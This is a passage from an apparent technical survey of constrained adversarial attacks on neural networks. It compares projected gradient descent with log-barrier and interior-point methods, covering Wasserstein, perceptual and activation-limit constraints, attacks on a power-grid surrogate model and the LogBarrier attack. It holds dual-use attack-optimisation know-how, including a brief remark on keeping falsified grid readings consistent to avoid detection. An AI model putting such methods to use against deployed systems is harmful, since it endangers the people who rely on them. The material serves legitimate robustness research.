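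### Two sets at once

Kouni and colleagues clip the final image to the pixel box. Clipping keeps a perturbation within an ℓp budget, but it can push one outside an ellipsoidal budget. For example, if the size of a two-pixel perturbation is δ₁² − 1.8δ₁δ₂ + δ₂², then (0.1, 0.1) has size 0.002. If clipping removes the change to the first pixel, the remaining perturbation, (0, 0.1), has size 0.01, which is five times as large.

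Projecting onto one set and then the other may miss the nearest point that satisfies both constraints, as with the ℓ2 ball and the pixel box. Suppose the constraints are q ≤ 0 and p + q ≤ 0, and the starting point (p, q) is (2, 1). Projecting onto q ≤ 0 first gives (2, 0), and projecting that onto p + q ≤ 0 gives (1, −1). Projecting onto p + q ≤ 0 first gives (0.5, −0.5), which already satisfies both constraints. Both results are permitted, but (0.5, −0.5) is the true projection, at a distance of 2.12 from the start compared with 2.24 for (1, −1).

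Dykstra's algorithm corrects this by remembering how far each set last shifted the point. Before it projects onto a set again, it undoes that set's previous shift. Here is the example in the unfavourable order:

| Round | Set | Before projection | After projection | Shift to undo next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q ≤ 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 1 | p + q ≤ 0 | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
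| 2 | q ≤ 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | p + q ≤ 0 | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

In the second round, undoing the first shift raises the point from (1, −1) to (1, 0). That point already satisfies q ≤ 0, so the algorithm drops the shift. Undoing the other shift leads back to (2, 1). Projecting from there gives the correct point, and a third round changes nothing.

For convex sets that have a point in common, Dykstra's algorithm converges to the nearest point, but usually only in the limit, so the attacker has to decide when to stop. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) stops once the shifts have almost stopped changing, or after 50 rounds. Its attack alters training data rather than test images, to increase the computation needed to remove a user's data from a model later, but it has the same kind of constraints, a norm ball and a valid range for each feature.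 With ten PGD steps and two sets, the attack needs at most 1,000 simple projections.

### The Wasserstein ball

The Wasserstein distance treats an image as a distribution of brightness and measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to produce another image. Shifting a black-and-white drawing sideways by one pixel changes some pixels by the maximum amount, so the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 1. But the Wasserstein distance is small, because no brightness moves more than one pixel. A Wasserstein ball can therefore model slight shifts, rotations and distortions.

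A transport plan Π moves an amount Πᵢⱼ from pixel i to pixel j, which are a distance Cᵢⱼ apart. Its entries cannot be negative, its rows must sum to the clean image, and its columns must sum to the new one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest value of ΣΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ over all such plans.

Even computing the Wasserstein distance between two images means solving a linear program with n² unknowns, or about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image. Projection is a quadratic program of similar size, which PGD has to solve at every step. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) made this practical in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* with two simplifications. They let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood and within one colour channel, which leaves about 77,000 unknowns. They also added an entropy term, which favours spreading the movement over many pairs of pixels.

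With the entropy term, the best plan is a product of three factors: one for the source pixel, one for the destination, and one that decays with the cost of the move. The algorithm sets the source factors so that the rows add up to the clean image, computes the destination factors from a formula, then adjusts the rate of decay with a Newton step to bring the total cost closer to the budget. On CIFAR-10, each projection took 30 to 40 iterations, and each iteration took about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images. The attack could run for up to 400 PGD steps, so the projections alone could take four to five minutes per batch.

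Wong and colleagues' method for projecting onto a Wasserstein ball returns a point inside the ball, but not the nearest one. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) measured the error on two random distributions at a distance of 0.797. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give a distance of exactly 0.5. The method gave 0.267, then 0.402 and 0.437 as Wu and colleagues weakened the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the point was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the method moved it to distances between 0.356 and 0.555. Weakening the entropy term reduced the error but raised the number of iterations from under 30 to about 200, and weakening it further caused numerical failures.

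These errors matter because PGD repeats the projection at every step. Each error pulls the image back towards the centre of the ball, so an attack with small steps makes little progress. Wu and colleagues found that PGD needed very large steps.

Their own method optimises the transport plan instead of the image. Each row of the plan must then be non-negative and add up to the clean pixel's value, and the plan as a whole must stay within a single budget. They first tried Dykstra's algorithm on these two groups of constraints, but it was sometimes very slow. They then put a penalty λ on transport. For a fixed λ, each row can be projected independently and exactly by sorting. If the resulting plan exceeds the budget, the method raises λ, and otherwise it lowers λ.

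Suppose a pixel has brightness 1 and one neighbour at distance 1, and a gradient step has produced the row (0.4, 0.9), where the first entry is the brightness that stays and the second is the brightness that moves. The nearest row that adds up to 1 is (0.25, 0.75), which moves 0.75 over a distance of 1. If the budget is 0.5, the method needs a penalty of 0.5 per unit of distance. Subtracting penalty times distance from each entry gives (0.4, 0.4), and the nearest row that adds up to 1 is now (0.5, 0.5), which meets the budget exactly.

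The search for the Lagrange multiplier typically took 15 bisection steps, compared with 79 iterations for the more accurate of the two working settings of Wong and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10. Each step was also five to seven times faster, so a projection was about 26 to 37 times faster overall. The attack was also much stronger. At a radius of 0.005, which allows half a per cent of the brightness to move by one pixel, it lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 3.4 per cent, while PGD with the approximate projection left it at 65.6 per cent. Wong and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 3 per cent, but at a radius of 0.1, which is twenty times as large.

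The projection is exact for the transport plan, though the resulting image need not be the nearest one in the ball. It also ignores the upper limit on pixel values. Clipping would reduce the image's total brightness, and the Wasserstein distance is defined only between images with the same total. Wu and colleagues wrote a slower solver that handles both constraints, and they recommend running it once at the end. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005, this raised the model's accuracy only from 0.2 to 3.4 per cent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many white pixels, it raised accuracy from 42.6 to 63.4 per cent at a radius of 0.1. Adding the pixel limit can therefore affect the result even when the main projection is fast.

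### Sets with no practical projection

The sets so far are convex and have structure that a specialized algorithm can exploit. Sets defined by a perceptual distance usually have neither property. A perceptual distance compares the activations that two images produce inside a trained network, and is meant to match human judgements of similarity better than an ℓp norm does. The images within a given distance need not form a convex set, so there may be several nearest points, and a search can stop at a point that is only locally nearest. Each gradient step of the search also needs a forward and backward pass through the network. If each search took 20 steps, a 100-step PGD attack would need 2,000 extra forward and backward passes.

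A similar problem arises when the attacker changes the short code that a decoder network turns into an image, but the constraint applies to the image. A small change to the code can change the pixels a lot, and finding the nearest permitted code would mean inverting the decoder in some way.

Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, use an inexact projection. They minimise the distance to the original image under the constraint that the model must be wrong. When a step violates the constraint, they bisect the segment between the new point and the last permitted one. Each trial needs a pass through the decoder and the classifier. If the constraint function changes at a rate of at most L, the search needs at most about log₂(L × length of the step / tolerance) trials. The same search would work for a limit on the size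 of the perturbation.

This method shortens the step, which fails in Yu's example because the iterate can get stuck at the edge of the set. Čermák and Adam therefore move the point back into the interior, along the gradient of the constraint, before taking the next step. All their iterates are strictly feasible, as in a barrier method, but nothing slows an iterate as it approaches the edge.

In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) attack models that classify an image from the parameters of a small network fitted to it. One of their attacks changes those parameters directly, but the budget still applies to the pixels. They found no immediate way to project, so after each attack step they take small gradient steps that reduce the violation until the constraint holds. They also remove the part of the attack's gradient that would change the pixels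 most directly. At the end they clamp the pixels to the permitted range and refit the small network. This procedure restores the constraint but does not search for the nearest permitted parameters.

Tabular data, such as loan applications, has constraints that relate one feature to another. Some are linear inequalities, such as the rule that an applicant cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. Projecting onto one linear inequality has a formula, so Dykstra's algorithm or a quadratic programming solver can handle several together. Non-linear equations are harder to project onto, such as the requirement that the monthly instalment times the number of months equal the total repayment. The number of months also has to be an integer, and with many integer features, finding the nearest valid record can become a combinatorial search.

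Physical systems impose equations as well. In an electricity grid, for example, the voltages determine how much power flows through each line. An attacker who falsifies grid readings may have to keep them consistent with these equations to avoid detection. The projection would then have to find the nearest solution of a large non-linear system at every PGD step.

### What a barrier can enforce

A log barrier can enforce a constraint only if the constraint can be written as differentiable inequalities and the set of allowed points has an interior, regardless of how hard projection is. For example, the ℓ0 constraint lets the attacker change at most k pixels. Projection is easy because the attacker keeps the k most useful changes and resets the rest. But a log barrier cannot enforce this constraint because the set has no interior. At any point with k changed pixels, even a slight change to another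 pixel violates the constraint.

| Constraint set | One projection | Log barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel box, ℓ∞ ball | Clipping | Possible |
| ℓ2 ball | Rescaling | Possible |
| ℓ1 ball and box | Sorting | Possible after splitting each change into an increase and a decrease |
| Ellipsoid | One diagonalisation, then bisection | Possible |
| At most k changed pixels | Keeping k changes | Impossible |
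| Wasserstein ball | Bisection over a transport price, with sorting | Possible for the transport plan, with equalities for the rows |
| Perceptual distance | No practical method | Possible, with a network pass per evaluation |
| Pixel budget behind a decoder | No practical method | Possible, with a decoder pass per evaluation |
| Linear inequalities between features | Quadratic program or Dykstra's algorithm | Possible if they leave an interior |
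| Non-linear equations | Usually a numerical search | Not on its own |
| Integer features | Combinatorial search in general | Impossible without relaxing them |

For perceptual distances and decoders, the attack can start from the unperturbed input. If the distance contains a square root, its gradient may be undefined at that input, but the attacker can use the squared distance in the barrier instead.

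The Wasserstein ball takes more preparation. The clean image corresponds to a plan in which nothing moves, so almost every entry is zero and the plan lies on the edge of the set. The attacker could start by spreading 0.1 per cent of each pixel's brightness evenly over its 24 neighbours. This moves each unit of brightness an average distance of about 0.002, within a limit of 0.005. A black pixel has no brightness to spread, so all entries in its row must stay at zero and the attacker has to leave that row out of the problem. The barrier would still have around 77,000 terms for a CIFAR-10 image, so it is hard to see an advantage over 15 bisection steps.

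A set defined by equations has no interior, but the attacker can often use the equations to eliminate variables. In the loan example, the attacker can change the instalment and the number of months and compute the total from them. In the electricity grid, the attacker can change the voltages and compute the flows. The equations then hold automatically, and the barrier can enforce the remaining inequalities, such as the maximum load of a line.

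If elimination isn't possible, the attacker can replace an equation h = 0 with −t ≤ h ≤ t for some tolerance t. This creates an interior, but a very thin one. With t = 0.001, any step that changes h by 0.002 or more leaves the set, so backtracking may shorten almost every step. This relaxation makes more sense when the real system also has a tolerance, for instance because its sensors are noisy.

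For integer features, the attacker can let the values vary continuously during the attack and round them at the end. The rounded record may violate a constraint that the continuous one satisfied. Suppose at most a tenth of all payments may be late. A record with 2.6 late payments out of 26.4 satisfies this, since a tenth of 26.4 is 2.64. It rounds to 3 late payments out of 26, which violates the constraint because a tenth of 26 is only 2.6. The attacker has to check the constraints again after rounding, and may have to search nearby integers for a valid record that the model still misclassifies.

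## What happened when barriers were used on such sets?

Few published attacks use a barrier on a set that is hard to project onto. In one of the clearest examples, *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) used a solver based on the log barrier to find conditions under which a neural network mispredicts the state of an electricity grid.

### A neural model of a power grid

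A grid's buses are the points where lines, generators and loads meet. Each bus has an active power, a reactive power (which does no net work but helps to hold up the voltage), a voltage magnitude and a voltage angle. Two of these quantities are inputs, and the AC power-flow equations determine the other two. At a load bus the inputs are the two powers, and at a generator bus they are the active power and the voltage magnitude. The equations are non-linear. For example, the active power that enters the grid at bus i is

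pᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢvⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where v and θ are the voltage magnitudes and angles, and G and B describe the lines.

Grid operators solve these equations frequently, so researchers train networks to approximate the solution faster. Parker attacked one such network, CANOS-PF, on a test grid with 14 buses. The network has about 7.5 million parameters and learned from 48,600 solved cases. Write N(x) for its prediction from the inputs x, and S(x) for the true solution. Parker's first problem looks for the largest error in one output:

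maximise Nᵢ(x) − Sᵢ(x) over x, subject to L ≤ x ≤ U.

Parker solved it once for each bus and then minimised the same difference to find the largest negative errors, which makes 28 problems. The second problem starts from a training point x₀ and looks for the smallest change that hides a low voltage:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖₁ over x, subject to Nᵢ(x) ≥ 0.94, Sᵢ(x) ≤ 0.90 and L ≤ x ≤ U.

Voltages are given "per unit", meaning relative to their nominal value, and the lower limit for a load bus is 0.94. In a solution, therefore, the network predicts an acceptable voltage while the real voltage is well below the limit. Pairing each of nine load buses with each of ten training points gives 90 problems. In both types of problem, Parker held the loads fixed and let the solver change only the generators' active power and voltage settings.

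Only the second problem rules out projection. In the first, the inputs have to stay within a box, so PGD could clip them and solve the power-flow equations again after each step. In the second, the voltage limits apply to the outputs. Projecting x₀ would mean finding the nearest inputs that meet those limits, which is the attack problem with a different norm.

### How IPOPT treats the equations and the bounds

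Parker gave both problems to IPOPT, a widely used open-source interior-point solver. IPOPT works with equalities and bounds, so any other inequality needs a slack variable. For example, the limit Sᵢ ≤ 0.90 becomes

Sᵢ + s = 0.90, s ≥ 0.

The solver uses barrier terms only for the bound, as −μ log s, and for the bounds on the inputs. The power-flow equations remain equalities, and the unknown voltages, angles and powers become extra variables. The network adds another set of equalities, which require its predicted values to equal N(x).

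With slack variables, the solver can start from a point that violates the limits. For example, if the true voltage at x₀ is 1.00, the solver can start with s = 0.01, which satisfies the bound but leaves an error of 0.11 in the equation. Newton's method then reduces this error.

Since Newton's method uses linear approximations, each step can leave a small new error. For the equation y = x², a step from (1, 1) that raises x by 0.5 leads to (1.5, 2), but the curve passes through (1.5, 2.25). The next step has to correct the difference of 0.25.

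IPOPT therefore does not need a strictly feasible starting point for the whole problem, but its intermediate points satisfy only the bounds. If the attacker stops it early, the current point may violate the voltage limits or the power-flow equations. A barrier attack that keeps every constraint inside a logarithm avoids this problem.

### What the solver found

IPOPT converged on 23 of the 28 largest-error problems. The errors reached 3.7 per unit in reactive power and 0.08 per unit in voltage magnitude. Voltage errors tended to be larger when the network overestimated the voltage. Parker takes this to suggest that the network has difficulty with low voltages.

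On the second problem, 64 of the 90 runs converged. The smallest perturbation that Parker lists changed one generator bus's voltage setting by 0.04 per unit, to 0.97. In most converged runs, the solver changed no more than two inputs, as one might expect from an ℓ1 objective. But some targets were much harder to reach, and one required changes to six inputs that added up to 1.03. The starting point also mattered, since the solver succeeded for all nine buses from two of the ten training points but for only three from another.

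The network's mean squared error averaged 0.7 across the 87 adversarial points from both problems, compared with 0.0003 on the training data. Many of the perturbations moved voltage settings close to their lower bound of 0.94, so Parker suggests adding more training data with voltages near that bound.

A local solver can miss a solution that exists, so the 26 failures do not show that the network is safe in those cases. For the same reason, 0.04 is only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation for that case.

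It can be hard to find out how much smaller the true minimum is, as Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, show for a problem without a neural network. They look for the smallest change δ in the loads after which no generator schedule p satisfies a simplified grid's constraints, Ap + Bδ + c ≤ 0. To turn "no schedule works" into ordinary constraints, they use Farkas' lemma. It states that the inequalities contradict each other exactly when there are weights w ≥ 0 with

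Aᵀw = 0 and wᵀ(Bδ + c) > 0.

For example, suppose a single generator with output p can produce at most 100 megawatts and has to cover a load of 90 + δ. The constraints are p − 100 ≤ 0 and 90 + δ − p ≤ 0. Adding them with weights of 1 cancels p and leaves δ − 10 ≤ 0, so any load increase of more than 10 megawatts is a successful attack.

Chevalier and Wheeler note that an interior-point solver can find a local solution to this problem fairly easily. Proving that no smaller attack exists is much harder. On a 14-bus grid, the commercial solver Gurobi found the smallest attack, of size 0.178, within an hour of global search, but its lower bound was still zero, so it had not ruled out any smaller attack.

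### Why convergence was surprising

Interior-point solvers such as IPOPT assume that the objective and constraints have continuous second derivatives. CANOS-PF violates this assumption because it contains many ReLU layers, and Parker calls it surprising that 74 per cent of the runs converged.

The jumps in a ReLU network's gradient can interfere with the solver's stopping test, which requires the gradient of the Lagrangian to be close to zero. For example, |u| has its minimum at 0, but its slope is −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so a solver can step back and forth across the minimum without ever passing the test.

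Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) observed this kind of failure in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*. They used IPOPT to choose an engine design and driving pattern that minimised the emissions predicted by a ReLU network. The solver moved between similar objective values and had not stopped after 3,000 iterations. When they replaced ReLU with swish, a smooth function that multiplies its input a by 1/(1 + e^(−a)), IPOPT converged in 25 iterations.

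It is not clear why Parker's runs did so much better. One reason may be that Parker counted a run as a success if it ended within 500 iterations at a point satisfying the constraints. The position of the solutions may also have helped. A ReLU layer is linear between kinks, so the solver has no difficulty if it ends up away from a kink. Many solutions to the second problem also had several inputs at their bounds or unchanged from x₀. At such a corner, the multipliers of the active constraints can often balance a jump in the gradient.

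*Deep Learning for Two-Stage Robust Integer Optimization* (2023) proposes using IPOPT, which is only a heuristic for ReLU networks, to find the worst-case input to such a network within a given set. The solver receives no second derivatives from the network because they are zero almost everywhere.

Yang and colleagues also reformulated the network to remove the kinks. They replaced each unit y = max(0, a) with

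y − s = a, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, ys ≤ 0.

Because y and s cannot be negative, the last constraint forces at least one of them to be zero. For example, a = 3 gives y = 3 and s = 0, while a = −2 gives y = 0 and s = 2. All these functions are smooth, but the constraints have no interior, so a log-barrier solver has to relax them slightly. IPOPT always found a local solution to this version of the engine problem, though some of these solutions were up to 10 per cent worse than the best known.

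Yang and colleagues applied the same formulations to adversarial images. They minimised the distance to the original image while requiring the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by a fixed amount. They point out that an attacker can easily add further constraints, such as requiring neighbouring pixels to change by similar amounts. This adds an inequality for every pair of neighbouring pixels. Projecting onto the resulting set would require solving a quadratic program, whereas an interior-point solver can handle the inequalities directly.

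### Adversarial images from an interior-point solver

Networks with smooth activations meet IPOPT's assumptions. In *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) generated adversarial MNIST digits for six such networks, which had between 167,000 and 274 million parameters. They minimised the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation while requiring a score of at least 0.6 for a chosen wrong class.

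They compared two ways to embed a network in the solver. The full-space formulation gives the solver a variable for every unit's output and an equality for every operation. The matrix of first derivatives has about as many non-zero entries as the network has parameters, and the solver reached its five-hour limit on the first network larger than 5 million parameters. The reduced-space formulation treats the whole network as one function, with values and derivatives supplied by the deep learning library PyTorch, so the problem has 805 constraints regardless of the network's size. IPOPT solved it for all six networks, and Parker later used the same approach for CANOS-PF.

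IPOPT also needs the second derivatives of the Lagrangian, in which each output of the network has its own multiplier. To avoid computing a separate matrix of second derivatives for every output, Parker and colleagues add a final layer that multiplies the outputs by their multipliers and sums them, then differentiate this sum twice. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the result is a symmetric matrix with about 307,000 distinct entries. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it would have more than 11 billion, so the method in this form does not scale to ImageNet.

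The ℓ1 size of the perturbations ranged from 2.0 to 5.9 in the reduced-space runs. A size of 2.0 equals turning two black pixels white. For the network with 5 million parameters, the full-space formulation found a perturbation of size 6.1 and the reduced-space formulation found one of size 5.9, so at least the full-space perturbation was not the smallest possible.

These results show that an interior-point solver can enforce a constraint on the output of a large network. They are weaker evidence of the attack's strength, because Parker and colleagues did not compare it with other attacks and the problem they state does not include the box constraint on pixel values.

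### Limits on internal activations

An attacker can also constrain the activations inside a network without limiting the size of the pixel changes. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020) did this in *D2B* to make perturbations follow the shapes and patterns already in an image. They published a later version in 2022 as *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*.

The attack uses a reference model, which may differ from the model under attack. Xu and colleagues choose a set of activations in it through which all information from the input has to pass. They then record how each activation is distributed over the training images. If Cᵢ(y) is the share of training images on which activation i is below y, an activation that starts at y may move within

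[ Cᵢ⁻¹(max(Cᵢ(y) − ε, 0)), Cᵢ⁻¹(min(Cᵢ(y) + ε, 1)) ].

The permitted range thus depends on how common the surrounding values are. Suppose an activation has a standard normal distribution and ε = 0.1. If it starts at 0, where values are densely packed, it may move between −0.25 and 0.25. If it starts at 1, it may move between 0.65 and 1.57, a range almost twice as wide.

Xu and colleagues take the activations just before a ReLU because the ReLU sets all negative values to zero. If they took the activations after it, the attack could change those negative values a lot without affecting the constraint.

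PGD would have to find the nearest image whose activations all lie within their limits, and there is no formula for that. A log barrier also caused problems. A step in the pixels can switch on units that were previously inactive and push an activation past its limit, where the logarithm is undefined. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a loss that stays defined outside the limits:

Lᵢ = k · [ max(0, y′ − y) / (high − y) + max(0, y − y′) / (y − low) ]ᵇ, with k = 100,000 and b = 200.

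Here y′ is the current activation, and low and high are its limits. Only one of the two fractions can be positive, and it measures the activation's change as a share of the change allowed in that direction.

They compared this with a linear loss that is zero until an activation has used 95 per cent of its room and then rises with a slope of one million. When an activation's room is 1, the two losses are:

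| Share of room used | Polynomial loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00007 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 13,400 | 40,000 |
| 1.00 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1.01 | 732,000 | 60,000 |
| 1.05 | 1.7 billion | 100,000 |

The polynomial is almost flat over most of the range and extremely steep near the limit. In the experiments, it converged faster than the linear loss and kept more examples within their limits. Xu and colleagues conclude that a linear penalty is too weak even with a large k.

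Strictly speaking, the polynomial is a steep penalty, because it stays finite at the limit and allows violations. The attack also keeps k fixed, so it does not trace a central path. It moves the pixels by the sign of the gradient, as PGD does under ℓ∞, so a huge gradient does not make the step larger.

The polynomial can still cause numerical errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, it overflows once an activation uses about 1.5 times its room. When a numerical error occurs, the attack returns to the last image that satisfied the limits, reduces the step size and continues. This resembles backtracking, but violating a limit triggers it only if the violation causes a numerical error.

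### How well the activation limits held

Xu and colleagues compared the polynomial with two other ways to enforce limits on activations. The first, clipping, replaces any activation outside its limits with the nearest permitted value during the attack. The clipped activation has a gradient of zero, so it no longer affects the pixels, and nothing brings the real activation back within its limits. The second is a two-step method that looks for permitted activations that cause a mistake, and then for an image that produces them. Such an image may not exist, because activations depend on one another.

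The test used an adversarially trained ResNet152, a deep image classifier, and let each activation move by 1 per cent of its range over the training set.

| Method | Examples within the limits | Average size relative to the limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier | 97% | 91% | 25.8% |
| Two-step optimisation | 0% | 204% | 21.9% |
| Clipping | 0% | 429% | 21.9% |

The polynomial succeeded more often than the other methods and broke the limits less often, while the others broke them every time. Each method updated the pixels about 1,000 times, but the reported step size for the polynomial was more than twice as large, which may account for some of its higher success rate.

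The main experiments used wider limits, based on the activation changes caused by the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD under ℓ∞ without the random start. At a setting called D²B40, activations could move by up to 40 per cent of the average change that BIM caused with a budget of 4 per cent of the pixel range. An attack counted as successful if the right class was no longer among the model's top five. On the adversarially trained ResNet152, D²B40 succeeded on 97 per cent of images, compared with 58 per cent for BIM at that budget.

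The higher success rate came with larger pixel changes. The largest change to a pixel was 22 per cent of its range for D²B40 and 4 per cent for BIM. To test whether people notice such changes, Xu and colleagues showed 252 participants pairs of original and adversarial images for five seconds each. The study covered 37 attack settings and 3,700 adversarial images. Participants who could not tell the difference would mistake the adversarial image for the original half of the time.

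With D²B40 on the robust model, they did so 36 per cent of the time. BIM had a similar rate only at a budget of 2 per cent, where it succeeded on 37 per cent of images. A third attack, which changes colours and textures, succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time, but participants took its images for real only 4 per cent of the time.

Xu and colleagues conclude that people cannot easily distinguish their adversarial images from the originals. That seems a little generous, since participants correctly identified the D²B40 image in 64 per cent of pairs. D²B40's advantage over BIM appeared mainly on the adversarially trained model. On an ordinary ResNet50, the two methods had similar human preference rates and produced similar model confidence in the wrong class.

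The experiment supports the choice of constraint more than the choice of optimiser, because adversarial training usually prepares a model for small pixel changes and D²B makes a different kind of change. The comparison with clipping and the two-step method is better evidence for the barrier because all three methods had the same limits.

### Projection when it is affordable, a barrier otherwise

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, give an explicit rule for choosing between projection and a barrier. They solve planning problems rather than adversarial attacks. These problems combine integer decisions with a trained network, such as deciding where to plant trees when a network predicts which will survive.

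Their method keeps two copies of the decisions. An integer solver updates the copy x, and a gradient-based or Newton method updates a continuous copy, u. An augmented Lagrangian makes the copies agree, through a multiplier for u = x and a quadratic penalty on the difference. The continuous part has to satisfy

A · [u; f(u)] ≤ b,

where f(u) is the network's output and [u; f(u)] stacks the inputs and outputs in one vector. An attack on a network has much the same structure if the attacker constrains both the input and the output.

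Zeng and colleagues recommend PGD when projecting onto the set of permitted inputs is computationally practical, as it is for simple bounds, and the log barrier when many linear inequalities on the network's output define the set. These inequalities are linear in the output f(u) but usually not in the input u, so the set may be non-convex, in which case a quadratic program could not compute the projection.

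Zeng and colleagues also tested both methods on the tree-planting problem, changing only the method for the continuous part. The results were equally accurate, but PGD was 9 to 21 times faster. This fits the first half of the rule, since the projection evidently took little computation in that test. They do not report a test on a set where projection takes a lot of computation, which is the case for which they recommend the barrier.

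No published study appears to compare a barrier attack with PGD on the same hard-to-project set under an equal compute budget. The comparison of the polynomial barrier with clipping comes closest. However, clipping activations differs from projecting the image, so that comparison does not show how PGD would have performed with a proper numerical projection.

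## How do attacks work that put the barrier at the decision boundary?

The best-known barrier attacks on image classifiers put the barrier at the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, rather than around the set of permitted perturbations. This is because they solve the min-radius form, in which misclassification is the constraint. Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman proposed the first such attack, LogBarrier, in *The LogBarrier adversarial attack* (2019). With Hoheisel, they extended it to distances without a useful gradient as ProxLogBarrier, in *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics* (2019).

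LogBarrier shrinks the perturbation while keeping the image misclassified, whereas PGD raises the loss while keeping the perturbation within a budget. Because LogBarrier has no budget, there is no norm ball to project onto. Projecting onto the set of misclassified images would not help, because under the ℓ2 norm this means finding the misclassified image nearest to the clean one, which is the problem the attack is trying to solve.

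PGD starts at or near the clean image and moves away from it, while LogBarrier starts at a misclassified image and moves towards the clean one. Every image on LogBarrier's path is misclassified, so the attacker can stop after any step.

### The LogBarrier attack

The slack in the constraint is the margin itself, so LogBarrier minimises

D(x′ − x) − μ log m(x′),

where D is the measure of distance. For ℓ2 attacks, D is the squared norm. The attack runs as follows.

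1. Add random noise to the clean image until the model misclassifies it.
2. Take a gradient step of fixed size on the objective.
3. Clip the pixels to [0, 1].
4. If the model now classifies the image correctly, move the image halfway back towards the previous one, and repeat until the model is wrong again.
5. When the steps become very short, or after a fixed number of them, reduce μ and continue from the current image.

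The first step is necessary because a correctly classified clean image is not strictly feasible. Each round adds fresh noise that is 1 per cent stronger than the last, so the strength doubles about every 70 rounds. The attacker could also start from a natural image of another class, but Finlay and colleagues found that noise gave starting points closer to the clean image. For tabular data, a record from another class would probably be better, since random noise would break most rules that relate features to each other.

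The starting point can determine which solution the attack finds. Suppose only one pixel may change, and the model misclassifies the image if the change is below −0.1 or above 0.3. An attack that starts at 0.6 and takes small steps will end near 0.3, although the boundary at −0.1 is closer to the original image. Finlay and colleagues suggest running the attack several times from different random noise, but did not do this in their experiments.

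For ℓ2, the direction in the second step is

−2(x′ − x) + (μ / m(x′)) ∇m(x′).

The first term pulls the image towards the clean one. The second raises the margin, and it grows stronger as the image approaches the decision boundary.

Very close to the boundary, the second term can be large enough to move the image a long way. The image may then land in a region where the model classifies it correctly, because the set of misclassified images need not be convex or even connected. The fourth step corrects this. It always ends, because the previous image was misclassified, and it keeps the pixels valid, because any point between two images in the pixel box is also in the box. Each trial needs a forward pass, whereas in the max-loss form the attacker can check the constraints without running the network.

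LogBarrier's backtracking tests only whether the model is wrong. Unlike the classical barrier method, it does not test whether the objective has fallen. Finlay and colleagues mention an alternative step-size rule that includes this test, but they did not implement it.

### An example with two pixels

Take a clean image x = (0.4, 0.3) and a linear classifier with the margin

m(x′) = 3x′₁ + 4x′₂ − 3.4.

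The clean image has a margin of −1, so the model classifies it correctly. The margin's gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and has length 5, so the decision boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away.

Suppose the noise has led to (0.9, 0.3), where the margin is 0.5 and the distance from the clean image is also 0.5. With μ = 0.05 and a step size of 0.5, the LogBarrier step is:

- gradient of the squared distance: 2 × (0.5, 0) = (1, 0)
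- gradient of the barrier: −(0.05/0.5) × (3, 4) = (−0.3, −0.4)
- sum: (0.7, −0.4)
- new image: (0.9, 0.3) − 0.5 × (0.7, −0.4) = (0.55, 0.5)

Both pixels are valid and the new margin is 0.25, so the attack neither clips nor backtracks. The distance has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. The perturbation is now (0.15, 0.2), which points straight at the boundary.

The next step moves away from the clean image. The margin has halved, so the barrier's gradient has doubled to (−0.6, −0.8), while the gradient of the squared distance is only (0.3, 0.4). The step leads to (0.7, 0.7), which is again 0.5 from the clean image, and raises the objective from 0.13 to 0.23. LogBarrier accepts the step anyway because the model still misclassifies the image.

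The third step leads to (0.45, 0.37), which the model classifies correctly. The point halfway back, (0.575, 0.533), is misclassified. It is at a distance of 0.29 and close to the solution for μ = 0.05. With a step size of 0.1, the second step would have gone only from 0.25 to 0.30.

In this example, the solution for any μ lies at a distance of (1 + √(1 + 50μ)) / 10 from the clean image:

| μ | Distance | Squared distance minus the minimum of 0.04 |
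|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.287 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.222 | 0.0095 |
| 0.001 | 0.2025 | 0.00099 |

The squared distance is convex and the constraint is linear, so the classical mμ bound applies. There is only one constraint, so the bound is μ, and the values in the last column are just below it.

The final image always lies slightly beyond the boundary. The attacker could remove most of the gap by bisecting the segment between this image and the clean one, which takes one forward pass per trial.

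### Why the logarithm helps against confident models

Very large logits can defeat PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and constraints on the margin can have a related problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) notes that the margin changes with the scale of the logits, and that extreme scaling may hide the gradient.

The logarithm removes the effect of the logits' scale. If a defender multiplies all logits by 100, the barrier term becomes −μ log(100 · m(x′)), which equals −μ log m(x′) minus a constant. The constant's gradient is zero, so the attack takes the same steps as it would with the original logits.

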